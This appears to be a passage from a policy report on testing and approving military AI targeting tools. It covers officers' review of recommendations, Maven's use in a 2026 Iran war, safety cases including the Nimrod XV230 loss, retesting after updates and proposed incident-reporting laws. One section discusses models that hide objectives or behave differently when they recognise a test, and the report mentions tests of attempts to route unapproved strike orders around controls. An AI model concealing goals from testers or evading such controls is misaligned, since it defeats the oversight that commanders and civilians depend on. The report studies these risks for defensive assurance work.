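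The testers also need to count the correct recommendations that officers refused. Suppose, as an illustration, that officers refuse one in ten of them.

| | Wrong recommendations (50) | Correct recommendations (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 10 | 855 |
| Refused | 40 | 95 |

Here the officers' review is useful, because it reduces wrong targets from 5% of the recommendations to about 1.2% of those approved. It also leaves 95 real military lorries unstruck, at least until someone checks them again. The commander has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, which depends on what those lorries could do to friendly soldiers.

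The 80% would be almost meaningless without the second column. An officer who refused every recommendation would catch all 100 planted errors, and one who refused four in five at random would catch about 80.

The interval of 71% to 87% also assumes independent trials, but some officers are better than others. If ten officers reviewed ten errors each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same officer, the interval would widen to about 67% to 89%. Testing more officers is usually better than testing the same few for longer, although some officers still need to work long shifts so that the test can measure the effects of fatigue.

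The testers should also report a catch rate for each time limit. The 80% might be an average of 95% when officers have 15 minutes and 65% when they have three. A commander who knows both figures can decide how many targets to give each officer.

### Review time in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran shows why such a commander would need to know. US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication. Project Maven has since stated that the pace rose to 5,000 in one day. Intelligence officials also aim to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour.

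Central Command has not published how many people reviewed these targets. If ten reviewers were always on duty, they would have a combined 14,400 minutes of working time a day. Keeping ten on duty would take 20 people working 12-hour shifts, about the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team in its exercises.

| Reported pace | Time per target with ten reviewers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 14.4 minutes |
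| 5,000 targets in a day | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour (goal) | 36 seconds |

These figures are illustrations and may be far from what happened. With 100 reviewers, 5,000 targets a day would leave almost half an hour for each target. Staff may have examined some of the targets before the war, and officers can discard a generated target or leave it for later. War on the Rocks puts the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If ten reviewers had looked only at the targets of those strikes, they would have had about 42 minutes for each.

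The averages may also overstate the time available for each target, because targets tend to arrive in waves. If 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets had come in one hour, the ten reviewers would have had only three minutes per target. The calculation also leaves no time for meals or handovers, and it assumes that only one person checks each target. Under the rewritten claim, which limits an officer to ten targets an hour, 5,000 targets a day would require 21 officers on duty at all times.

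Schwarz criticised this pace in the BBC report that MyJoyOnline carried, calling the trend "a race to the bottom". She argued that putting speed and scale first leaves "very little time for meaningful verification" that a target is not civilian, and that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to rely on it.

Louis Mosley of Palantir rejected the suggestion that his company's software rushes commanders. He described Maven as a support tool that brings together information people used to collect piece by piece, and said decisions are faster because this is more efficient. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, similarly said that AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his promise on 11 March that humans would "always make final decisions"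 on what to shoot. The Pentagon, citing operational security, would not tell the BBC who would be responsible if something went wrong.

Cooper's promise is about formal control, so it does not address Schwarz's doubt that the final decision involves much checking. Mosley's argument is better. If the software gathers in seconds what a staff officer once needed two hours to find, three minutes with the complete evidence could be worth more than 15 minutes with half of it. But this depends on the software gathering the right evidence and on officers using the time to read it. A planted-error test at both speeds could settle the question for a particular unit, but no results from such a test on Maven appear to be public.

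On the war's first day, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed 168 people, including around 110 children. Pentagon officials have faced questions about whether tools such as Maven helped to identify the target. The BBC report contains no answer, and old data or human error can lead to a wrong target without any AI.

Shereshevsky raises a different worry, which applies even if every target is correct. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back, sometimes because they could not find or strike everything. For example, he compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. He and Yuval Shany argue that having so many targets could lead to much more destruction without anyone breaking the law. He acknowledges that the argument is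 theoretical, and that even without AI, armies in a bitter war might strike as widely as they could.

An ordinary planted-error test would miss this effect, because it counts every refusal of a correct target as a mistake. The testers could add lorries that are certainly military but have little value as targets, such as a broken-down one beside an occupied house. Experienced officers would agree in advance that declining these is reasonable. If the officers in the test decline most of them at four targets an hour but approve most of them at 20, the pace is partly determining their decisions.

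## Judging whether the evidence supports approval

After these tests, the armed force has records of blocked strike orders, detection rates and planted errors that officers caught or missed. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence justifies fielding the platform. The results come from a test copy on particular days, but the decision is about an installation that will be in service next year. Engineers connect the two with an assurance case, a written argument that links specific claims about a system to the evidence for them. If the claims are about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

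### Claims, evidence and argument

The claim is what has to be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what somebody observed. The argument is the reason that observations made in one situation support a claim about another. For example, if a lorry detector made no mistakes on 1,497 civilian lorries, that result alone covers only those lorries. The argument for applying it to a planned campaign might be that the region, cameras and weather in the test matched those of the campaign, that the software version is the same, and that the vendor had never seen the images.

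Richard and colleagues consider the argument linking evidence to safety claims the weakest part of the case for AI agents, because the assumptions that normally connect a test to real use are less likely to hold for agents. A test can meet every procedural requirement and still provide little evidence about how the system will behave in service.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds an example safety case for an insulin pump, one layer at a time. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The developers first define each term, including which pump they mean and what counts as routine. They then make a separate claim for each known hazard, such as low blood sugar or infection, and keep dividing the claims until evidence supports each one directly. After every layer, they look for ways it could be wrong.

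### How a reviewer attacks the case

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as video of the detector labelling a school bus as a missile launcher. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the testers' images turn out to come from the vendor's training data, the detector may still be good, but the test no longer shows it. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of challenge because nothing has visibly failed.

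The pump's developers might find that their design document does not match the pumps they ship, or that hospitals use the pumps in unplanned ways. They might also learn that the pump's materials cause allergic reactions, a hazard missing from their list. Hawkins lists five possible responses: show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons to trust a doubtful document, set rules for users, or monitor for the problem in service. If the developers add allergies to their list, they also need to add a claim and evidence for that hazard.

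Other researchers call these challenges defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up could make that claim false. They propose recording each defeater on a standard card, with who raised it, which version and conditions it applies to, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt another review. They would also keep rejected challenges so that later reviewers can see the reasons for rejecting them. They have tried the cards on only two case studies, but the extra paperwork is probably worthwhile for a platform that changes every few weeks, because a reviewer could otherwise lose track of which version a challenge was about.

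Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of common faults in safety cases, and most of them could occur in a case for a military AI platform. Some safety cases leave out hazards. A case for the lorry detector might cover wrong labels but omit the possibility that a civilian lorry parks where a military one stood an hour earlier. Other cases describe a plant as its engineers designed it rather than as it now is. A case for an AI platform would have the same fault if it used test results from a copy with the approval step switched on as evidence about an installation where somebody has switched it off.

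People writing later documents can also mistake assumptions for facts. In one of the regulator's examples, an early document includes the assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later documents present this as established. The pass mark for the lorry detector relied on an assumption that officers would catch 95% of its mistakes, and someone writing a later document could easily cite that figure as a finding.

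### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that the crew received warnings of fire and smoke 11 minutes later. They turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but the aircraft exploded minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

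The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger had built up through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Most of the wreckage had disappeared. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, initially responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But British and American accident investigators had confirmed the main findings of an earlier military inquiry, which also blamed fuel and the duct.

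The Nimrod's safety case should have caught the problem. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the Review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a failure by each organisation. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

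The ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. The team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and later rated hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have helped, but few knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review said this should have been a "wake up call".

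Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence from another version of the aircraft and another setting, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the air force had been using its ageing Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

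### How an independent sign-off can be empty

A reviewer's signature is evidence only if the reviewer might have refused to give it. QinetiQ's representatives would have signed whatever the reports contained, because they had not read them. Their signature still looked like a second opinion, because QinetiQ had not designed the duct or written the reports.

The signature probably also did some harm, because it gave the project team a reason not to look more closely. Each of the three organisations involved could assume that another had done the reading.

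A customer can guard against this with little effort by asking the reviewer for a list of challenges raised, including unsuccessful ones, and for the results the reviewer recalculated. It can also plant errors in the file, much as testers plant wrong targets for officers. If the reviewer does not notice that a test report has the wrong software version on its cover, the customer should not put much trust in the reviewer's signature.

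### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would start from the dangers rather than assume safety. The armed services or their regulator would write them, and front-line crews and maintainers would play a major role. Each aircraft or other platform would have one concise case and one register of risks. The Review also called for an independent airworthiness regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010.

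In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of documents written for their "thud factor" and recalled that officials had signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, whom Hawkins cites, goes further and argues that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Hawkins's answer is to make developers search for challenges from the start.

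The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still uses the old name, "safety case", and defines it as an argument that a system "is safe", which is almost exactly the wording Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

Writing the safety case in-house is also harder for an AI platform than for an aircraft, because no army knows how Anthropic trained Claude. But an army knows how its officers work at night, so it can write the argument itself and require vendors to supply evidence for their own parts of the platform. If it also leaves the argument to Palantir, it will be in much the same position as the Nimrod project team.

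### What observed behaviour cannot establish

Some safety claims may be impossible to verify with tests that only observe a model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, mostly civilian. They argue that these documents increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while the usual tests observe only its outputs. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so running more tests of the same kind does not distinguish them.

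They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though a fragile claim can still be true.

This argument about proof is convincing, but behavioural tests still have some value. A model that hides an objective imperfectly may reveal it during testing, so a long and varied series of tests that finds no hidden objective should raise a reviewer's confidence somewhat. Nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how well the model can hide one. Evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test suggests that the increase should be small.

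Seth and Sankarapu also want outside checkers to examine models' internal activity. They cite research in which simple statistical detectors, called linear probes, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the probes need access to the model's internals, which outside checkers seldom get. Anyone using them on a military model would also have to argue that its deception would resemble the deception in the experiments. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

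They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, such as bias or resistance to specified disturbances. Tests can show that a model *has* a capability, because one success is enough. It is therefore reasonable to test the claim that a detector copes with rain of a given intensity, but not the claim that a model will never work against its users.

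### Narrower claims that evidence can support

Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that the available evidence on military agents cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that testers could support several narrower claims if the methods mature.

The safety claim is limited to one role in stated conditions, so testers can sample from a defined set of situations. For example, an agent may propose strikes on parked vehicles in one region, using six named sources.

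A program that blocks forbidden actions before they happen can enforce a rule such as "no strike order inside this boundary", but not "avoid excessive harm", because nobody can write that as an exact condition for the program to check.

**Measured variation between runs.** Testers report how much an agent's results differ when it repeats the same problem. If it produces a usable plan in 93 of 100 runs, the claim can state a probability of success instead of promising success every time. Variation also matters when comparing systems, because a vendor's reported improvement could be due to chance if it is smaller than the normal variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite research which found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were that small.

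Narrow claims can also reduce the need to know whether a model has hidden objectives. If a language model ranks targets but cannot send orders, and officers also see a source that the model did not write, the safety case no longer has to show that the model's intentions are good. These restrictions limit the possible damage but do not eliminate it, because a model could follow every rule and still rank the wrong lorry first.

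### A small assurance case

Suppose an armed force wants to approve a tool that recommends parked lorries as targets. It makes this claim:

> In this version, with its settings as of the test date, the tool and the officers who review its recommendations will on average approve as targets no more than one in every 10,000 civilian lorries that the tool examines. The claim applies to clear days from June to September in one named region.

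The argument uses the same calculation as the detector's pass mark: there are at most 20 wrong recommendations, and officers reject 95% of them. The evidence in the table is invented.

| What has to be true | Evidence | Reviewer's challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards has no serious omissions | A workshop with analysts, officers and pilots | A civilian lorry may have taken a military one's place since the video | The tool now rejects video more than five minutes old, and testers have checked this |
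| The tool mislabels fewer than 1 civilian lorry in 500 | No mistakes in 1,497 independent trials | The testers filmed only in summer | The claim ends in September |
| The tool works only in the tested conditions | It refused all 400 test videos from bad weather or other regions | An administrator can switch this rule off | Two people must now approve the change, and the log records it |
| Officers reject at least 95% of wrong recommendations | 20 officers reviewed ten planted errors each and missed one of the 200 | The planted errors may be easier to spot than the tool's real ones | Open |

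Each of the two error rates is tested against its limit at 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are within their limits may be only 90%. A force that wants 95% confidence in the whole claim needs a stricter test of each rate.

The open challenge is more serious. The tool made no mistakes in its 1,497 trials, so the testers planted errors taken from an older version and from rainy days. The current version's rare mistakes on clear days may involve lorries that also look military to people. If officers caught only half of these mistakes, they could approve ten civilian lorries for every 10,000 examined, ten times the limit.

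More testing would not easily close this gap. If the tool's true error rate were 1 in 5,000, testers would need about 500,000 civilian lorries to collect 100 real mistakes.

### Four possible decisions

**Approve.** This would be wrong here, because the open challenge affects the number on which the whole claim depends.

**The force could approve the tool with limits or an expiry date.** It could require officers to consult a source that does not depend on the target's appearance, such as a report from someone on the ground, before approving any target. That source is much less likely to make the same mistake as the tool and the officer. The approval would end on 30 September, or earlier if the version changed. A named officer would be responsible for collecting the tool's real mistakes. This seems the best choice if a second source is normally available.

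**Requiring more tests** makes sense when a feasible test could change the decision. For example, if nobody had checked whether the tool rejects video from other regions, testers could find out in a day.

The force should refuse approval if officers had missed 40 of the 200 planted errors, or if it had no second source and could not tolerate the possible harm. It should also refuse if the vendor withheld the evidence needed to judge the claim.

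The second option is attractive because it lets everyone move on, and it is easy to abuse for the same reason. Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, a project can go ahead with "caveats" on its safety case, but the responsible official should consider how people will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether they create new dangers or interact badly. A rule that the tool may be used only on clear days is of little use if nobody has told the night shift. Requiring a second source might create a new danger by leading a hurried officer to accept a rumour as one.

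The procedure warns against rushing these questions to meet a deadline, and asks for a plan to remove the caveats later. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, similarly says that if teams cannot yet meet a requirement, they should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A date is important in such a plan; many of the Nimrod's open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work.

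Reaching the pass mark may not be enough either. British defence policy is to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* applies this to all defence activities. The legal duty it cites protects employees, not foreign civilians, but the same reasoning is useful for targeting. If a ten-minute check would prevent half of the remaining mistakes, a force should have a good reason for leaving it out, even if the tool has already reached the pass mark.

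### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers should report what the evidence supports, and somebody else should decide whether to field the system. As Richard and colleagues explain, an authority outside the test organisation usually makes this decision, weighing the evidence alongside military need, cost and schedule. Testers who made the decision themselves would be under pressure to adjust their findings to fit it.

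The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the owner of a safety case to be one of the managers who run the plant and to understand the case. For the lorry tool, that suggests the owner should be the senior commander whose officers will use it. The vendor can't accept the risk on the commander's behalf, and the programme office has too much interest in launching the tool. The document the commander signs should include a plain statement of what is unknown, such as "We do not know how often our officers will catch this tool's real mistakes."

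Operational urgency can justify the commander accepting more risk, but it does not change what the evidence shows. Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at a town from launchers that look like ordinary lorries, and people could die before the tool's tests are finished. The commander might reasonably use the tool for 72 hours in one sector, with the gap in testing still marked as open. Changing the entry to "Tolerable" because the need is urgent would repeat the project team's mistake with H73.

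The commander should also compare the tool with what the force would do without it. If tired officers working from raw video would approve strikes on more civilian lorries than officers using the tool, delaying its approval endangers civilians as well as soldiers. If nobody has measured this, the argument that urgent approval protects civilians is much weaker than the argument that it protects the force's own troops. An emergency approval should be in writing and should lapse unless the commander signs again.

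The people who sign an approval are rarely the ones in most danger. Officials accepted the risk that XV230's crew flew with, without reading the reports carefully, and a civilian lorry driver has even less say in such decisions than the crew did.

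## Checking again after updates and during use

A test result describes a platform, its users and its surroundings at the time of the test. All three change, so the approval for the lorry tool expires.

The vendor may replace the model with one that is better on average but worse at recognising fuel tankers. The vendor can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, as xAI did with Grok. A new data connection may bring in video from a type of camera that the testers never used. After two months, an agent that adds to its memory every day will be working from notes that no tester has read. Officers who have seen a month of good recommendations may check the next one less carefully. An enemy who works out what the tool overlooks will exploit that weakness.

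*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and recommends that testing continue after fielding, though the office has not yet issued a formally approved policy. The office is right about continued testing but dismisses fixed configurations too quickly. On a classified network, a model normally changes only when somebody installs a new one, so an armed force can keep one version in place long enough to test it. This is harder when the vendor runs the model in its own cloud and updates the safeguards itself, as OpenAI does. The contract must then require the vendor to announce each change.

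### Thirty days from release

US policy treats an old model as a risk in itself. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (9 January 2026), Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also listed testing, certification and security authorisation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

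Many of the rules on testing AI are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them. One is Directive 3000.09, which requires more testing after changes. Another is a 2024 manual that requires test data independent of the contractor's training data (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Anyone reviewing a platform's test results should therefore ask which requirements the board has waived for that platform.

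Hegseth said in a speech that obstacles such as testing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. There is a good case for this view, because delay keeps the old model's faults in use. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 civilian lorries a month. If the current version mislabels 20 of them and the new one would mislabel 10, a six-month delay means 60 extra mistakes. A new version may also close a security hole that an enemy knows about. The existing delays are hard to defend. Courtney reports that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, and War on the Rocks puts a single authorisation at 12 to 18 months.

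But the lorry example works only if somebody knows the new version is better. War on the Rocks argues that the department lacks the staff, computing power and methods to find this out so quickly, and relies on vendors' benchmarks instead. The deadline may even slow adoption, because officers who run into failures that nobody warned them about will stop using the model. Courtney adds that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and that no service has to accept another's test results. When a test is waived to save time, the commander doesn't get the information it would have provided.

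Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its "mission impact". Mission impact could include mistakes, but he did not require anyone to count them.

A 30-day rule makes much more sense for an assistant that summarises emails than for software that recommends targets. A May 2026 draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* partly reflects this difference. It would limit the same 30-day goal to centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, and it would keep the existing testing requirements. It is unclear whether Maven Smart System would qualify, since several commands share it but use it for a particular kind of mission.

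### What to retest, and when

The tester first freezes the version and labels it. The label should cover the model, its standing instructions, the connected tools and data sources, the settings and a copy of any agent's memory. A digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, will later show whether anything has changed. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the customer can't fingerprint it but can send it the same few hundred questions every day and watch for changes in the answers.

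The force should also decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Error rates in each condition, then planted errors with officers |
| New standing instructions | Every task the instructions affect, and the safeguard classifier |
| New tool or data connection | Permissions, and attempts to send an unapproved order through the new route |
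| Changed approval, permission or log setting | The test for that function, the same day |
| Growth in an agent's memory | The same tasks with an empty memory and with a copy of the current one |
| New region, season or enemy tactic | Fresh field footage |
| New unit, or a faster pace of work | Planted errors |

The approval should also have an end date, because officers' habits can change without anyone reporting a change.

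Regression tests, a fixed set that testers repeat on every version, show whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers should compare the versions case by case as well as by their averages. Suppose the old and new models each find 950 of the same 1,000 military lorries, but the old model found 30 of the 50 that the new one misses. The scores are identical, yet officers who have learned the old model's weaknesses will be looking for the wrong mistakes. Testers should also add new cases each time, in case the vendor has learned what is in the fixed set.

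If the new version passes, a few users should get it first. Reviewers then take a random sample of real decisions and check them some weeks later, when there may be better evidence of what each lorry was carrying. The sample should include refused targets. It should also include video in which the tool found nothing, because a missed lorry produces no recommendation to review. The truth about some decisions will never be known, and reviewers should report what share these make up instead of counting them as correct. Someone has to be responsible for this work, and respondents for three of the ten projects in GAO's survey could not say whether anyone would monitor their system continuously.

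The force also needs thresholds for rolling back to the previous version. One unapproved strike order should be enough to trigger a rollback. For ordinary errors, the threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose 2% of the old version's labels were wrong, and a second analyst rechecks 500 random labels from the new version without seeing the first analyst's answers. If the error rate hasn't changed, about 10 will be wrong. A force that rolls back at 18 or more errors will abandon an equally good version 1.3% of the time, but it will catch a doubling of the error rate only about 70% of the time. Rolling back at 16 or more raises these figures to about 5% and 85%.

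Rollback works only if the previous version still exists, so the contract should stop the vendor from withdrawing it too soon. The force also has to restore the copy of an agent's memory saved before the update. Otherwise the old model will start with whatever the new one wrote there.

### What fits into 30 days

Suppose a vendor releases a new model for the lorry tool, and the force receives it the same day. The force has already tested the previous model. It has test scripts, stored video, ten available officers and permission to run the new model on its network.

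| Days | Work | What the force learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install and label the version on the test copy, list the changes | Which tests to repeat |
| 4–5 | Run scripts for the 1,000 attempts to send an unapproved order, the permissions and the log | Whether the update opened a way round the controls |
| 4–8 | Run the model on stored video of 1,497 civilian lorries and a similar number of military ones | Error rates in the recorded conditions |
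| 6–12 | Let skilled testers attack the model and its safeguard classifier | New weaknesses, but no reliable failure rate |
| 9–14 | Collect the new model's mistakes and model the planted errors on them | Material for the officers' test |
| 15–18 | Have each officer review 200 recommendations, 5% of them wrong | A catch rate based on 100 errors |
| 19–20 | Let a reviewer challenge the updated assurance case | Whether the commander should allow a limited release |
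| 21–30 | Let five officers use the version while reviewers check every decision | Early signs of unexpected problems |

At ten recommendations an hour, each officer needs 20 hours, or two shifts, to complete the test. The testers don't have to repeat the part where officers work without AI, because a new model does not affect it.

The schedule has no spare days, so if the testers find a fault on day 12 and the vendor repairs it, most of the schedule should be repeated and the force will miss the deadline. The limited release also proves little by itself. If the five officers together handle 60 recommendations a day and make no mistakes in ten days, the rate of wrong decisions could still be as high as 1 in 200.

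Several tests can't be done in four weeks. Testers can't film snow in June, build up three months of an agent's memory, or learn whether officers will still check recommendations carefully after a long run of good ones. A force that has to meet the deadline should therefore approve the update only for conditions it already has on video, and keep the old version for everything else.

Monthly updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A model exactly at the permitted error rate has a 5% chance of completing the 1,497 trials without a mistake. If 12 such versions arrived in a year and the testers used fresh lorries each time, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

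Earlier access would help. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 requires agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If military testers were included, they could have nearly twice as long. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed making such reviews mandatory, including after substantial modifications. But their reviews would test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons, so they would not show whether a model can recognise a lorry.

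### Investigating a wrong target

If an officer approves a strike on a lorry that turns out to have been carrying flour, investigators should first stop anyone from repairing the platform, because a vendor who fixes the fault may erase the version used in the strike. They need the logs, that exact version with its instructions and memory, the original video, and a record of what the officer saw. They should also interview the officer before news of the outcome changes how the officer remembers the decision.

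The investigators can then replay the case on a test copy.

| Possible error | Check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replace the input with a correct one, such as current video instead of yesterday's | The tool now gives the right answer |
| Model | Give the model correct input | The answer is still wrong |
| Interface | Compare the model's stored output with the officer's screen | The screen hid a warning or showed an old label |
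| Human judgement | Show the same screen for the same time to officers who do not know the outcome | Most of them refuse the target |

If most of the other officers also approve the target, then the mistake probably has more to do with the screen, the time limit or the training than with the first officer. Testing a language model takes many replays, because a single replay will usually miss a mistake that the model makes once in 20 runs.

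The errors can also combine. The video may have been a day old, the date on the screen too small to notice, and the officer in a hurry. Investigators should check whether correcting each error alone would have prevented the strike, which may be true of all of them.

The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot reached a similarly mixed conclusion, but about an older sort of automation. No official findings on an incident involving a platform like Maven Smart System appear to be public. The same is true of the strike on the school in Minab, so outsiders can't say whether AI had any part in it.

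### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The law firm Wiley noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the largest military AI suppliers to report some of these incidents. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

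The bill covers companies that have or are seeking Department of Defense AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years, or use a model from a company that did. Palantir could be covered because it uses other companies' models.

These companies would have to report their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. Vincent reports that they would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. After receiving a report of a national security incident, the defense secretary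 would have seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress.

The seven-day limit starts only when the company discovers that the problem is material, and the company could spend months deciding that. The 90-day certification also fits badly with the 30-day rule, since a platform could receive three new models between certifications.

The bill is mainly aimed at spies and disloyal employees. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that Banks made the same argument in an October letter to Hegseth. Published accounts of the bill mention no duty to retest a model after an update, no outside check on what companies certify, and no duty for the armed forces to report their own mistakes. If an officer approved the flour lorry because the screen hid a warning, the bill would probably not require a report.

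Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), goes further. Before AI could support lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and had logs, fallback procedures and continuous monitoring. Contractors' incident reports would have to identify the affected model and the effect on missions, but would not have to include what the operator saw.

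Some of this could become law through the annual defence authorisation acts. The 2026 act, already law, requires a team to develop standards and testing procedures for AI models across the department. The House committee's draft for 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, with access to the relevant logs. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that the remedies were in place before using the system again. Wiley considers parts of the draft vague and warns that it could make contractors less willing to share unfinished models.

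The House draft also orders a new policy on fielding systems after material changes and periodically reviewing approved ones. The policy would cover software that recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would set up its own repository of failures and near misses and require systems to record how they selected targets. It would also give more work to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two thirds.

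None of the 2027 provisions is law yet. A Senate vote to take up its version failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Members were still fighting over other parts of it in early December.

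The Banks–Gillibrand bill has gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Banks has also worked on a reporting requirement for the defence act, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, so part of the bill may pass that way. But a related House proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would only give companies voluntary guidance. For now, an armed force that wants a report within 72 hours has to require it in the contract.

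## What can be checked without access to the system

Most people who want to check a vendor's claim, including legislators, journalists, researchers and officials in other countries, will never get a copy of the platform and have to work from documents. It is much easier to refute a claim from documents than to confirm one. Palantir's manuals, for example, show that its software does not always require a person's approval, but no manual can confirm that an approval step is switched on in a particular headquarters.

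Claims that use words like "always", "never" and "cannot" are the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. A claim that a product is "responsible" is nearly impossible to refute unless the vendor defines the word.

### What each kind of document can prove

The table ranks public sources roughly by how much they can prove about a system in service, with the strongest first.

| Source | What it can refute | What it can support | Main weakness |
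|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Claims about permissions, records and management | That a control existed and staff used it when the auditors looked | Auditors seldom test the AI |
| Court filing | Claims that either side makes elsewhere | Technical facts that a well-informed opponent did not dispute | Each side writes to win |
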